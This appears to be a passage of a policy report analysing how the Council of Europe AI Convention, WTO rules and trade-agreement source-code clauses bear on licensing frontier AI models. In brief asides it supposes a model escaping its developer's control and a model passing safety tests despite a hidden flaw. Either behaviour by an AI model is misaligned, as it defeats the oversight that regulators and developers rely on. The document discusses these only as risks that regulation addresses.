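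The federal clause applies to countries where states or provinces control some AI regulation. Such a country may make a reservation, a formal statement limiting the obligations it accepts, to fit its constitutional division of powers, but its central government remains bound. The Convention permits no other reservation. Where a matter belongs to the states and the constitution does not oblige them to legislate, the central government must inform them of the Convention's provisions "with its favourable opinion" and encourage them to act, though it need not succeed.

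If the United States ratified with this reservation, California's refusal to act on a matter within its powers would not put the country in breach. That defense would be weaker where Congress had displaced state law. Under the FRONTIER Act as introduced, for example, the federal government could hardly blame the states for failing to act in areas the act closed to them.

### How much obligation is left?

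Critics of the Convention complain that its exclusions and options leave governments with few obligations. A party could treat its most sensitive systems as matters of security or defence, rely on voluntary promises from companies, and consider bans without adopting any. It might then comply with nearly everything the Convention requires for frontier models without changing its law.

Enforcement is weak too. Within two years of joining, and periodically afterwards, each party must report on what it has done. A conference of the parties can make non-binding recommendations on how to interpret the text. Parties that disagree must seek a settlement by negotiation or another peaceful means of their choice, and neither can take the other to a court or tribunal under the Convention unless the other agrees. A party can leave on three to four months' notice.

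The drafters reply in the explanatory report that countries have different legal systems and use AI in very different settings, so each needs room to choose its measures. Every party must address the risks from companies, though the means vary, and the drafters expect parties that have not applied the full obligations to companies to develop their approach over time. According to CoinGeek, Thomas Schneider, who chaired the drafting committee, said the negotiators never intended to create new substantive human rights but wanted each party's existing level of protection to apply to AI as well. Flexibility also attracts governments. North Macedonia's justice minister, Igor Filkov, particularly welcomed it when the country signed in May 2026, according to the news site Meta.mk.

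Schneider's argument about applying existing standards to AI works best where existing protection is strong. A person in a Council of Europe country can already take a human rights complaint about an AI system to the European Court of Human Rights, after trying the national courts. The argument works less well for frontier safety, because human rights law has no settled standard for whether a model is too likely to help someone build a weapon or to escape its developer's control.

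### Who has ratified

The EU was the first to ratify, on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). Bosnia and Herzegovina followed on 28 October, according to the October list in the Council of Europe's monthly *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026). The November list shows no further ratifications.

The Convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including three by member states of the Council of Europe. The EU counts towards the five but is not a member state. Three more ratifications are needed, at least two of them from member states. The Convention then enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month waiting period ends. If the fifth ratification came on 10 December 2026, the Convention would take effect on 1 April 2027.

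The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026) counted 21 signatures in September. The Dutch database lists no EU country among the signatories, since the EU signed as a body. The ratifications still needed from Council of Europe member states will probably have to come from the 14 other European signatories, including Britain, Norway, Ukraine and Switzerland. A conference in Zurich in September discussed Switzerland's path to ratification.

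Some websites wrongly report that the Convention is already in force. An update dated August 2025 to Werner (2024), *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*, gave 1 November 2025 as the Convention's starting date and listed Britain, France and Norway among the countries that had ratified it. The Dutch database shows that Britain and Norway had only signed, and it does not list France.

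### What the American signature means

The United States signed on the first day, under President Biden, but has not ratified, so it has no duty to carry out Article 16 or to report to the other parties. As a signatory, it does have a modest duty under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose. The United States never ratified the Vienna Convention, but it has long accepted many of its provisions as customary law.

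Such a duty would rarely affect a decision about frontier models. Because the treaty allows voluntary measures, Congress could reject every licensing bill before it, or President Trump could withdraw the voluntary review of new models, without defeating the treaty's purpose. A law that barred every American authority from protecting people against rights violations by AI systems would be harder to reconcile with that purpose.

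A government that has signed a treaty can end the duty by sending a letter saying it does not intend to join. The Clinton administration signed the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, but in 2002 the Bush administration told the United Nations that the United States did not intend to join it. The Dutch database shows no comparable US statement about the AI Convention. A later administration could still ratify the convention based on the 2024 signature.

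### Agreements that are not binding

The Hiroshima Process, a set of G7 agreements on advanced AI, produced guiding principles and a code of conduct, both adopted on 30 October 2023. The code asks organisations that develop advanced AI systems to test models before and after release, including through outside experts, to publish what the models can and cannot do, to share information about incidents and to protect models against theft. Governments may each encourage this in their own way while they work on more detailed regulation. In 2024 the United Arab Emirates was invited to join 49 other countries in a "Friends Group" that promotes the process, according to an editorial in the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National.

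Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. The United States and China did not sign. The signatories committed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The Call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk.

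The San Francisco Declaration followed on 16 November. The National reported that the United States, the United Arab Emirates and eight other countries committed to protecting supply chains, software and knowledge, as well as the sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure on which AI systems depend. A government would do this mainly through security rules and export controls. The declaration concerns keeping AI technology out of the wrong hands, so a country could honour it fully without testing whether a model is safe to release.

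None of these agreements can legally conflict with a treaty, because the states concerned did not intend to create obligations under international law. Companies cannot be parties to a treaty between states, so the promises that OpenAI or Microsoft made in Paris have no force under treaty law either. If outside testing under the Paris Call clashed with a trade agreement, the trade agreement would prevail because only it is binding. A government therefore could not cite the Call to excuse a breach of the trade agreement, though it might cite the Call as evidence that other countries take the same danger seriously.

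A national law can make the contents of these agreements binding. Ruritania could require developers to follow the Hiroshima code as a condition of every permit. A company that then skipped outside testing could lose its permit, and the obligation to test would come entirely from Ruritanian law. Because the code's wording is general, Ruritania would have to write its own rules on which tests to run and what result counts as a pass, so that developers know how to keep their permits.

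The agreements may still conflict in practice. Under the Paris Call, signatories share alerts about serious incidents, while the San Francisco Declaration commits governments to guarding sensitive knowledge. If a model found a new way to break into power stations, a useful alert might have to describe the method. A government that had joined both agreements would have to decide how much to tell countries that had signed only the Paris Call.

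## Would requiring a licence breach world trade rules?

A country can require a licence for frontier models without breaching the rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose 166 members have agreed to limit their barriers to trade. Whether a licence complies depends mostly on how the country writes and runs it. A government could defend a licence that any developer can get by passing published tests, but would struggle to defend one that domestic firms can avoid.

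Suppose a company in Freedonia has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and wants to sell Ruritanian businesses access to it over the internet. Ruritania's AI office bars the company from selling until it has a licence. Both countries belong to the WTO, and Freedonia complains.

### Good or service?

The WTO has separate agreements for goods and services. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) covers goods, and the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT) adds rules on product regulations and testing. The General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) covers services. Governments have more freedom under GATS because several of its main obligations apply only in sectors a government has chosen to open.

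AI can be a good or a service, as Sekine (2024) explains in *EUs AI Regulation and International Economic Law*. A robot with AI inside it is a good, while a system that gives customers information directly is a service. The classification is unsettled for products such as car navigation, which a company can sell as a phone app or as a separate device. *Generative AI in Cross-Border Trade*, an article in the Journal of World Trade, argues that treating generative AI as a good in general is untenable. The Freedonian company sells access and keeps the model on its own servers, so GATS fits its business better. If the company sold a file that customers could download and keep, Freedonia could more plausibly argue that the rules on goods apply. A law can fall under both sets of rules if it affects trade in both goods and services.

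WTO members still disagree about how their rules apply to digital trade. From 1998 they agreed not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions such as software downloads, but that agreement lapsed in March 2026, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026). By May, 60 members had agreed to ban these duties permanently among themselves. Other members could now try to tax a downloaded AI model as well as require a licence for it.

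A broadly worded WTO commitment can cover a technology that its drafters did not have in mind. Ruritania might still object that the WTO agreements date from the 1990s and do not mention AI, but China made a similar argument and lost when the United States challenged its restrictions on foreign music. China had opened the distribution of sound recordings to foreign companies, but argued that this covered only physical discs. The WTO's Appellate Body, which hears appeals in trade disputes, ruled that the commitment also covered music sent over the internet.

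### What Ruritania promised

Each WTO member has a GATS schedule, a list of the service sectors it has opened to foreign suppliers and the conditions it has kept. If Ruritania has not listed the relevant sector, it has no duty to let Freedonia's company in or to treat it as well as local companies.

At least 77 countries have made commitments on data processing, the obvious heading for a general-purpose model. But the same model can also mark essays, draft contracts and interpret medical scans. Many schedules follow a 1991 United Nations list of services, which has no heading for a system that does all of these. In a case about payment cards, a WTO panel classified a bundle of services by the integrated service that customers received. By that logic, a commitment on data processing would probably cover access to a general assistant but would not cover a diagnostic service built on the same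 model, if Ruritania had kept medical services closed.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Soprana's (2022) doctoral thesis on the 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act, shows how much can depend on a country's schedule of commitments. The draft set requirements for AI systems that assess students. Most EU countries had fully opened secondary education to foreign suppliers, but Cyprus, Finland, Malta and Sweden had made no commitment. Italy might therefore breach GATS by applying a rule that Finland could apply freely.

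### When a ban counts as a quota

Article XVI of GATS forbids Ruritania to limit the number of suppliers or the volume of business in a sector it has opened, unless it listed that limit in its schedule. In the leading case, US–Gambling, Antigua and Barbuda complained in 2003 that American laws stopped its online betting companies from taking bets from people in the United States. The United States had opened "other recreational services" without excluding gambling. In 2005 the Appellate Body ruled that a complete ban on supplying a service over the internet amounted to a quota of zero, so the laws breached the American commitment even though they set no numerical limit.

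Sekine reads Article XVI broadly. In his view, if the AI Act keeps a service off the EU market and the EU did not list that restriction, the EU breaches the article and needs an exception to justify it. This reading goes too far for an ordinary licence. Almost every safety standard keeps out some suppliers, and GATS has a separate article on licensing requirements and technical standards, which would be largely redundant if every refusal counted as a quota. Ruritania can argue that its permit sets a quality standard that any number of suppliers may meet, whereas the American laws kept out every online bookmaker.

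That argument fails if the permit acts as a cap. Ruritania would have a quota if it issued only three permits a year, and in practice a quota of zero if its AI office never accepted applications. The proposed Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is more open to challenge than Ruritania's permit because the act offers no way to get permission. The United States would therefore probably have to defend it under an exception if the relevant sector is open to foreign suppliers.

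### Equal treatment

National treatment applies only in sectors that Ruritania has opened. It requires Ruritania to treat foreign services and suppliers at least as well as similar domestic ones. Services are similar ("like", in the treaty) if they compete for the same customers. A rule that is the same for foreign and domestic suppliers can still be discriminatory if it puts foreign suppliers at a disadvantage in practice.

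A threshold of 10^26 operations applies to every developer regardless of nationality. But suppose Ruritania's own companies have only trained models with up to 5 × 10^25 operations, and these compete with the Freedonian model for the same business customers. The permit then burdens only foreign developers. Ruritania would answer that larger models are more dangerous. Even if that is true, it might have to argue this under the exceptions, because in a 2016 case involving Argentina the Appellate Body held that a government's regulatory purpose is not a separate part of the GATS test for less favourable treatment.

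Ruritania would find a revenue threshold, such as the $500 million in California's and New York's laws, harder to defend than a compute threshold if every Ruritanian developer fell below it. Training compute has at least some connection with what a model can do, while revenue mainly reflects who can afford to comply, and a small company can release a dangerous model. Ruritania would do better to rely on compute and let its AI office also designate smaller models on published grounds, as the European AI Office can.

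Under the most-favoured-nation rule, if Ruritania gives one country's suppliers an advantage, it must give the same advantage to suppliers from every other member. The rule applies even in sectors that Ruritania has not opened, apart from exemptions it listed when it joined. If the AI office clears models from an ally in two weeks and holds Freedonia's for a year, Freedonia can complain. A separate GATS rule covers accepting test certificates from some countries before others.

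Criteria based on nationality already draw complaints. According to Third World Network, China told the WTO's services council in June 2026 that the EU should delete or revise cybersecurity criteria that single out "high-risk suppliers" and "countries with cybersecurity concerns". Requiring a local office is also risky. The International Center for Law & Economics, an American research group that campaigns against such rules, argues that the local-presence requirements in a draft EU cybersecurity scheme amount to quotas of zero for foreign suppliers. Ruritania could reduce this risk by requiring a local emergency contact instead of a local subsidiary.

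### Rules for running a licence

Article VI of GATS covers licensing. In open sectors, Ruritania must apply its rules reasonably, objectively and impartially, decide complete applications within a reasonable time, and tell applicants the status of their application if they ask. For all services, it must give suppliers a way to have administrative decisions reviewed. Ruritania risks breaching the article if its AI office leaves an application unanswered for a year or refuses one without any route of appeal, even if the office's safety tests are excellent.

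Members were also supposed to negotiate further rules on the content of licences. Until they do, Article VI:5 sets the test. Licensing requirements must be objective, transparent and no more burdensome than necessary to ensure the quality of the service, and the licensing procedure must not itself restrict supply. Freedonia wins only if the requirement fails one of these criteria and undermines a commitment, and if Freedonia could not reasonably have expected the requirement when Ruritania made that commitment.

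Both sides have a case on the last condition. Soprana's thesis points out that negotiators in the 1990s and early 2000s may not have foreseen AI-specific standards, which helps Freedonia. Ruritania could reply that governments have always licensed dangerous activities, so a licence requirement for a new one should not come as a surprise.

The phrase "quality of the service" is a more awkward problem. Ruritania's tests check whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. A customer who uses the model to write invoices gets the same quality whether or not the model passes. Ruritania could argue that safety is part of quality, but if the panel disagreed, it would have to justify the permit under an exception.

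Several dozen members have accepted more detailed duties under the 2021 Reference Paper on Services Domestic Regulation. These duties include publishing the licensing requirements, giving indicative deadlines, charging reasonable fees and keeping the licensing authority independent of the suppliers it regulates. The paper does not require a licence to be the least burdensome possible. A government that followed it would have good answers to most complaints about procedure. It would find it harder to defend a legislative vote on each company, as in Jayapal's charter plan, because a legislature can refuse for any reason.

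### If the model is a good

The TBT Agreement applies to products in every sector, so Ruritania could not rely on having kept a sector closed. But the agreement would cover its permit only if the permit counted as either a "technical regulation" (a mandatory rule that sets the characteristics of an identifiable product) or a procedure for checking that products comply.

Soprana (2024), in *Compatibility of emerging AI regulation with GATS and TBT*, concludes that the EU's AI Act is a technical regulation because it applies to identifiable products that use AI, sets their characteristics according to risk, and is compulsory. Ruritania's compute threshold is less certain to qualify. It counts the operations used to train a model, which are part of how the model is produced, and the TBT Agreement covers production methods only if they relate closely enough to the product's characteristics. A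 test of what the finished model can do would fit more easily. WTO panels have also interpreted "characteristics" broadly. In a dispute over palm oil, a panel treated a biofuel's eligibility to count as renewable energy as one of its characteristics.

Ko, a South Korean trade official, argues in a Korean-language article on the AI Act (2026) that the TBT Agreement assumes tangible goods that stay the same after testing. But a developer may update a model every few weeks, so Ruritania must decide which updates need another test. If it required a new permit for every small change, Freedonia could argue that the procedure is stricter than necessary.

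If the agreement applies, Ruritania has four main duties:

- *Non-discrimination.* It must treat Freedonian models no less favourably than like models from home or elsewhere. A rule that affects foreign models more can survive if the difference comes entirely from a legitimate distinction that Ruritania applies even-handedly, so it can raise its safety reasons earlier than under GATS.
- *Necessity.* The rule must not restrict trade more than a legitimate aim requires, taking account of the risks if Ruritania fails to achieve it. Health, safety and national security are all legitimate aims. Freedonia has to prove its case here, whereas Ruritania has to prove that an exception applies under GATS.
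- *International standards.* Ruritania must base its rule on a relevant international standard if there is one, unless the standard would be ineffective or inappropriate. If it follows the standard for a legitimate aim, a panel presumes that the rule is no unnecessary obstacle, though Freedonia can try to prove otherwise.
- *Notification.* If no international standard exists or Ruritania departs from it, and the rule may significantly affect trade, Ruritania must send other members a draft early enough to consider their comments.

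The duty on standards is milder under GATS, which only requires a panel to take account of international standards that the country applies. By August 2025 the main international committee on AI standards, run jointly by the standards bodies ISO and IEC, had published 37 standards and was working on 47 more, on subjects such as terminology, risk management and bias. Even if Ruritania uses these where they fit, it must set its own pass mark for dangerous abilities wherever no standard supplies one.

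### What members have said about AI rules

The EU notified the WTO's TBT Committee of its draft AI Act in November 2021. In March 2022 China raised a "specific trade concern", a formal way to question another member's rule without starting a dispute. It objected that the definition of an AI system was too broad and that European authorities could demand source code. The EU answered that the definition was deliberately neutral between technologies and drew on one from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. It added that authorities would need to give reasons for requesting code. From November 2022 China also questioned the testing procedures and the size of the fines, and the EU replied that the fines were modelled on those in its data protection law.

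A hand count of the WTO's database up to June 2025 found more than 500 notifications on digital products and about 50 specific trade concerns. These covered drones, 5G equipment, connected devices and medical software as well as AI, so the committee has discussed AI less than these totals suggest. Across all products, members had made 56,314 notifications and raised 846 concerns by November 2024. The committee's minutes on digital products contain few detailed technical solutions, and governments settle many concerns privately.

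Following the procedure is an easy precaution for Ruritania. It would learn about objections while it could still change the law, and notifying a draft does not concede that a model is a good rather than a service. The EU notified its Act even though it generally favours applying services rules to digital products.

### The general exceptions

If Freedonia proves a breach of GATS, Ruritania can invoke Article XIV, which permits measures necessary to protect public morals, public order, or human life and health, among other aims. Article XX of GATT has similar exceptions for goods, although it does not mention public order. The TBT Agreement has no such list, because a panel considers the government's reasons when it decides whether there is a breach.

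Ruritania could easily name a qualifying aim. Keeping people from getting help with biological weapons protects life. Preventing cyberattacks on power stations could fall under public order if they pose a genuine and serious threat to a fundamental interest of society. The US–Gambling panel let governments define public morals partly by their own values. Scholars disagree about how far that freedom should go, and Soprana's thesis describes proposals to limit it using international human rights law. This disagreement matters more for tests of political content than of weapons knowledge.

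The harder requirement is that the permit be "necessary". A panel weighs the importance of the aim, how much the measure contributes to it and how much it restricts trade. It then considers whether a less restrictive alternative was reasonably available. Few aims are more important than preventing mass death, but keeping a product off the market restricts trade about as much as any measure can, so Ruritania needs good evidence that the permit works.

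Nobody can count the disasters a permit has prevented, but in a 2007 case about Brazil's ban on imported retreaded tyres, the Appellate Body accepted that a government may rely on reasoned predictions if it has evidence for them. Ruritania could present tests in which comparable models gave useful help with weapons, and cases in which developers found such a problem through testing and fixed it before release. The permit would look less useful if Ruritanians could download an equally capable model from abroad without restriction.

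Freedonia can then propose an alternative, such as disclosure, which California requires; annual audits, which Illinois will require; or an emergency power to remove models from the market. Such laws make it hard for Ruritania to argue that only a licence is practical. But an alternative counts only if it gives the level of protection Ruritania has chosen. A disclosure duty would not be enough if Ruritania wants every model checked for weapons knowledge before it goes on sale.

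The emergency power is Freedonia's best alternative because its company keeps the model on its own servers and can switch it off, as Anthropic did with two models in June 2026. Ruritania would have to show that serious harm could happen before officials noticed the danger and acted. If anyone can download a model's files, a later order could not recall the copies, so a permit is much easier to justify. Ruritania might strengthen its law by setting a short deadline for hosted models and allowing longer tests for downloadable ones.

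Freedonia might also argue that Ruritania should have negotiated an AI agreement before acting alone. The panel in US–Gambling accepted a similar argument, faulting the United States for not holding talks with Antigua first. The Appellate Body rejected it because talks have an uncertain outcome and so were not a real alternative to a law. By the same reasoning, Ruritania could license models without waiting for a treaty.

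### Where defences fail

Even a necessary measure must satisfy the opening paragraph of the exception, known as the chapeau. A government may not apply the measure in a way that discriminates arbitrarily or unjustifiably between countries with similar conditions, or that makes it a disguised trade restriction.

The United States lost US–Gambling at this stage. The Appellate Body accepted that the US bans on remote gambling were necessary to protect public morals and public order. But another statute appeared to let American companies take remote bets on horse races, and the United States had not shown that its bans applied equally to foreign and domestic companies. An EU ban on seal products also failed at this stage in 2014. The judges accepted the ban's moral aim but found that the EU had handled the exemption for indigenous hunters unfairly.

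Freedonia should therefore read the exemptions in Ruritania's law most carefully. Suppose the permit does not apply to models already on the market when the law takes effect, and most of those are Ruritanian. Freedonia would point out that an old model can be as dangerous as a new one, though a sympathetic official might see the exemption as a sensible transition. Ruritania could avoid the problem by giving every developer, old or new, the same amount of time to apply. It should also be wary of exempting its own universities or a state-backed company, unless it can explain why their models pose less risk.

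Sekine concludes that the AI Act can be consistent with WTO law. Soprana is more pessimistic in a thesis, warning that governments may struggle to satisfy the chapeau. They differ partly because Sekine assumes the Act does not discriminate, since its text treats foreign and European companies alike, although he acknowledges that it could discriminate in practice. In a later article, Soprana finds a potential conflict with both GATS and the TBT Agreement, but the article deals with the Act's outright bans on uses such as social scoring. Those bans resemble the American gambling laws more than the Act's duties for frontier models, under which a model can stay on sale as long as its developer complies. The finding is therefore more relevant to a ban on superintelligence than to Ruritania's permit.

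Trade agreements also have a security exception with a different test, which matters mainly for export bans.

### Can anyone enforce the rules?

Whether Ruritania won or lost on the points above, a ruling might not matter, because the WTO's Appellate Body has too few judges to hear appeals. It normally has seven and needs three to hear a case. WTO members appoint judges by consensus, so one objection is enough to block an appointment. JURIST's *US blockage of judges disables World Trade Organization appeals court* (2019) describes how American objections left the body with too few judges. The United States blocked the selection of new judges for the 100th time on 25 September 2026 (McLoone, *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*, 2026). In April it had told other members that its fundamental concerns about the system remained unaddressed (USTR, *U.S. Statements at the April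 21, 2026, DSB Meeting*, 2026).

A government that loses before a WTO panel can now appeal to the Appellate Body, which cannot hear cases, so the ruling never takes effect. Trade lawyers call this an appeal "into the void". The United States made such an appeal in February 2026, after a panel ruled on some of its tax credits (Kanth, 2026, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*). In *Ending the WTO Dispute Settlement Crisis*, Lester considers it extremely difficult for members to enforce their rights through complaints while this continues.

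Members keep using the system despite the paralysis, and had brought 55 new cases by October 2026, according to The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026). Many losing governments choose not to appeal. Jorge Castro, head of the WTO's legal division, counted four appeals to the Appellate Body, which cannot hear them, over the past year, as well as three resolutions and three settlements, the Mail & Guardian reported. Members have also authorised the EU to retaliate against the United States in a dispute over olives, according to a WTO summary published by SUFE, a Shanghai university, in *WTO members grant EU authorization to impose countermeasures against US*.

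Some members, including China, Brazil and the EU, set up an interim arrangement in 2020 to have arbitrators hear appeals in their disputes with each other, in place of the missing court. The loser of a dispute between Ruritania and Freedonia can block the ruling by appealing to the missing court only if at least one of the two countries hasn't joined the arrangement. Trade law therefore limits an AI licence in the EU more than one in the United States, which hasn't joined.

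American officials may not need a WTO ruling to put pressure on Ruritania. On 24 November, Brazil asked for a panel on extra duties that the United States had imposed after two investigations under its own trade law (WTO, *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States*, 2026). The United States blocked the request (McLoone, *US Blocks WTO Review Of Sweeping Tariffs On Brazil*, 2026). It can block only the first request, so Brazil can get a panel if it asks again, but Brazilian exporters have to pay the duties in the meantime. If Freedonia were a large economy willing to act in the same way, it could punish Ruritania for a lawful permit long before a panel had ruled.

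## Can trade and investment agreements stop a regulator from inspecting or refusing a model?

Trade agreements rarely prevent a regulator from refusing a model, but they can restrict how it inspects one. Many forbid governments from requiring a foreign company to hand over its source code (the instructions its programmers wrote) before it can sell its software. Under investment treaties, a regulator can still refuse a permit, but the company may be able to claim compensation.

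Negotiators wrote few of these rules with AI in mind. In *AI-Related Disciplines*, Li and Tanita (2024) counted 214 regional trade agreements that had digital trade provisions by November 2023. Only five dealt specifically with AI, mostly by encouraging countries to cooperate. The binding limits on an AI regulator come from general clauses about software.

### Four source-code clauses

A trade agreement between two countries can prevent one country's AI regulator from inspecting the code of a company from the other before issuing a permit. Whether it does depends on which existing clause the two countries copied into the agreement.

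| Agreement | What a government may not demand | When a regulator may still see the code |
|---|---|---|
| US–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA), Article 19.16 | Source code, or an algorithm expressed in it, as a condition of import, distribution, sale or use | For a "specific" investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or court case |
| Trans-Pacific agreement (CPTPP), Article 14.17 | Source code of mass-market software, on the same condition; software for critical infrastructure is exempt | No access exception for regulators, though a government may require changes to the code |
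| EU–UK agreement, Article 207 | Source code, whether or not as a condition of sale | Under laws protecting the public safety of users online, and for courts and competition authorities |
| EU–Singapore agreement, Article 11 | Source code as a condition of import, export, distribution, sale or use | For inspection, examination or enforcement, before or after sale, under laws with a legitimate public aim |

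Only the USMCA clause mentions algorithms. The chapter's text, in the International Trade Administration's *Digital Trade* (2023), defines an algorithm as "a defined sequence of steps, taken to solve a problem or obtain a result", which covers nearly everything a computer does.

The CPTPP, whose members include Japan, Canada and Britain, covers less software but gives regulators less room to inspect the software it covers. Under the wording in the Open Rights Group's *Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership*, an assistant sold to the public would probably count as mass-market software, while a model built for one bank would not. To see the assistant's code, Ruritania would have to rely on the agreement's general exceptions and prove that seeing it was necessary to protect life or public order.

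The EU–UK exception limits public safety to safety "with regard to users online", according to the text reproduced in Most Favoured Nation's *Digital Trade Rulez*, a trade newsletter. This wording covers a model that defrauds its users more clearly than one that helps somebody release a virus among people who have never used it. The clause adds that the general exceptions can apply to certification procedures, and Ruritania could argue that a permit based on safety tests is such a procedure.

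The EU–Singapore agreement, in force since February 2026, gives regulators the most freedom. The *Agreement on digital trade* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) says that legitimate aims may include "safe and trustworthy artificial intelligence". A separate article forbids countries from requiring prior authorisation for a service solely because it is provided online, but a footnote confirms that they may still require it on other policy grounds. A country may therefore require a permit because a model may be dangerous.

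None of the four clauses stops Ruritania from refusing a model that fails its tests. Under the USMCA wording, Ruritania could be in breach if it refuses a model only because the developer would not hand over the code.

### Does a model have source code?

These agreements don't define "source code". Eight academics, including Jones and Collins, warned a House of Lords committee in written evidence that computer scientists have no settled definition either. Because an undefined treaty term takes its ordinary meaning, they think a panel might reasonably extend the source code clause to algorithms, training data and related components.

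For model weights, the narrower reading of "source code" seems stronger, because weights are numbers that training produces, not code that a programmer writes. The EU's 2026 rules on evaluating general-purpose models list source code and model weights separately, which suggests that regulators see them as different, although one side's regulation cannot settle what a treaty means. The USMCA clause protects an algorithm only if it is expressed in source code. Freedonia could argue that a trained model is an algorithm because it multiplies and adds its inputs in a fixed order, but the weights are stored in a separate file from the source code.

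Training code is source code by any definition, but the USMCA clause only forbids demanding a program's source code as a condition for selling that program or a product containing it. A developer sells the model but not the training program, so Ruritania could argue that it may ask for the training code before it permits the model. This argument would fail under the EU–UK clause, which protects source code whether or not anyone is selling the software.

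Ordinary testing should be the easiest kind of access to defend, because an evaluator who sends a model thousands of questions through an interface sees its answers but no code. However, a 2021 study for German consumer organisations by Kristina Irion, a law professor at the University of Amsterdam, argued that clauses protecting source code would also protect the interfaces that auditors need, according to Euractiv's *EU Artificial Intelligence regulation at risk in WTO e-commerce deal, study says* (2022). The code that runs an interface may well be protected, but using the interface does not require reading that code.

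Jones and colleagues say that, beyond asking questions, thorough auditors may also need the model's weights, the intermediate values it computes as it works, and the developer's training records. Some newer agreements make it easier to get part of this information. The UK–Ukraine agreement, for example, protects an algorithm embedded in source code but not descriptions of it in any other form, "including in prose". A regulator could therefore require a written explanation of how the model works without breaching the clause.

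### Looking before anything goes wrong

A licensing authority examines models before release, when there may be no accident or complaint to investigate. Critics say the USMCA exception does not help at that stage. The American consumer group Public Citizen objects in its *Comment to USTR on USMCA Review* (2025) that a regulator may be unable to justify an investigation until it has seen the code. Jones and colleagues report the criticism that such wording leaves no room for advance oversight like that in the EU's AI Act.

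India may face the same difficulty under its new agreement with the EU. In *How India's New Free Trade Agreement with the EU Limits AI Governance*, Kushe (2026) reads the agreement's exception for investigations, inspections and examinations as applying only once a case is under way. She contrasts it with India's agreement with Britain, which explicitly mentions algorithmic accountability, though the British agreement also refers to investigations and proceedings.

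The critics may be reading these exceptions too narrowly. The words "inspection" and "examination" do not ordinarily imply that anyone suspects wrongdoing. Food inspectors, for example, also visit kitchens that no one suspects of violations. "Specific" could mean only that the regulator must name the model and say what it is looking for. On that reading, Ruritania's review of one company's application is a specific examination.

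Freedonia can reasonably reply that the clause bans demands for code as a condition of sale, and that little of the ban would be left if every permit application counted as a specific examination. A panel would probably accept a demand prompted by something about the model, such as a high score on a weapons test, but be sceptical of a form requiring every applicant to upload its code. The EU–Singapore clause avoids this dispute by expressly allowing access "prior to or following" sale.

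If Ruritania is bound by the USMCA wording, it could ask for tests and documentation in the application and open a written examination of the code only when the results raise a question. But it might then never examine the code of a model that behaves well in tests despite a hidden flaw.

### How a clause changed the EU's AI Act

There is one documented case of a source-code clause changing an AI law, the EU's AI Act. In January 2021, while the Commission was drafting the Act, Irion presented a study warning of the problem to members of the European Parliament and the Commission (University of Amsterdam, *New IViR study says EU position on source code endangers AI regulation*, 2021). She later obtained internal papers through a freedom of information request, as Euractiv reported in *How trade commitments narrowed EU rules to access AI’s source codes* (2023).

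Most Favoured Nation reports that the European Commission's trade department, in a note dated 9 April 2021, asked for changes to the draft AI Act to make it fit the EU–UK agreement. The draft gave outside auditors and public authorities "full" access to the source code of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The department wanted to delete "full", let auditors see the code only to check whether a system complied, and require everyone who saw the code to keep it confidential. The proposal the Commission published later that month included all these changes.

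The final Act, adopted in 2024, further restricts access to the source code of high-risk systems. Under Article 74, authorities can see source code only if they need it to assess compliance and have exhausted other tests and checks, or found them insufficient. The provision on auditors no longer mentions source code, but it gives them access to the trained model and its relevant parameters as a last resort. The papers link the April 2021 edits to a trade agreement, but they do not show that trade law caused these later restrictions, which lawmakers could have wanted for other reasons.

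Another organisation had trouble getting papers on the same subject. According to the European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission's refusal to give full public access*, the Commission withheld some of them because they might help its negotiating partners at the WTO and elsewhere. The Commission granted wider access in September 2024, after the Act had passed. During most of the debate, legislators and the public could not easily tell which limits came from trade policy.

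The EU AI Act treats frontier models differently. Lawmakers added its rules on general-purpose models after the 2021 draft, and the European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office request access through interfaces or other technical means, "including source code". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) adds access to weights and hosting infrastructure, and the ability to alter a model's internal state during a test. Evaluators may get as much access as the developer's own employees. These rules took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. In urgent cases, the Commission can also keep a model off the market after a preliminary finding that its provider has broken the Act.

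Jones, Irion and colleagues conclude that trade commitments forced the EU to scale back its regulatory ambitions. Their conclusion is fair for the 2021 draft of the AI Act but does not describe the EU's present powers over frontier models. A trade panel would also find those powers easier to accept because the Commission must issue a decision about a particular model, specify the access it wants and keep that access appropriate to the evaluation.

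### Protection against forced transfer

Governments wrote these clauses to stop other governments from making companies hand over technology to enter a market. A regulator could pass the code to a local competitor, and the foreign company might never prove it. The Australian foreign ministry's *Chapter Summary* (2016) promised software companies that they would not have to hand over valuable source code to sell in a Trans-Pacific country. The European Commission's *EU-Singapore Digital Trade Agreement enters into force* likewise describes the clause as protection against protectionism.

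*Comments on USMCA Review* (2025), by the American technology lobby CCIA, argues that the USMCA's digital rules have proved flexible enough for governments to change their laws. It points out that other countries have since put similar rules in their own agreements, without American involvement.

Jones and colleagues answer that the governments accused of forcing transfers have not signed treaties with these clauses. They also doubt that the clauses add much to existing protection. Article 39 of TRIPS, the WTO's intellectual property agreement, already requires members to protect information that is valuable because it is secret, if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The article protects the owner against dishonest commercial use of the secret but does not stop a regulator from examining it.

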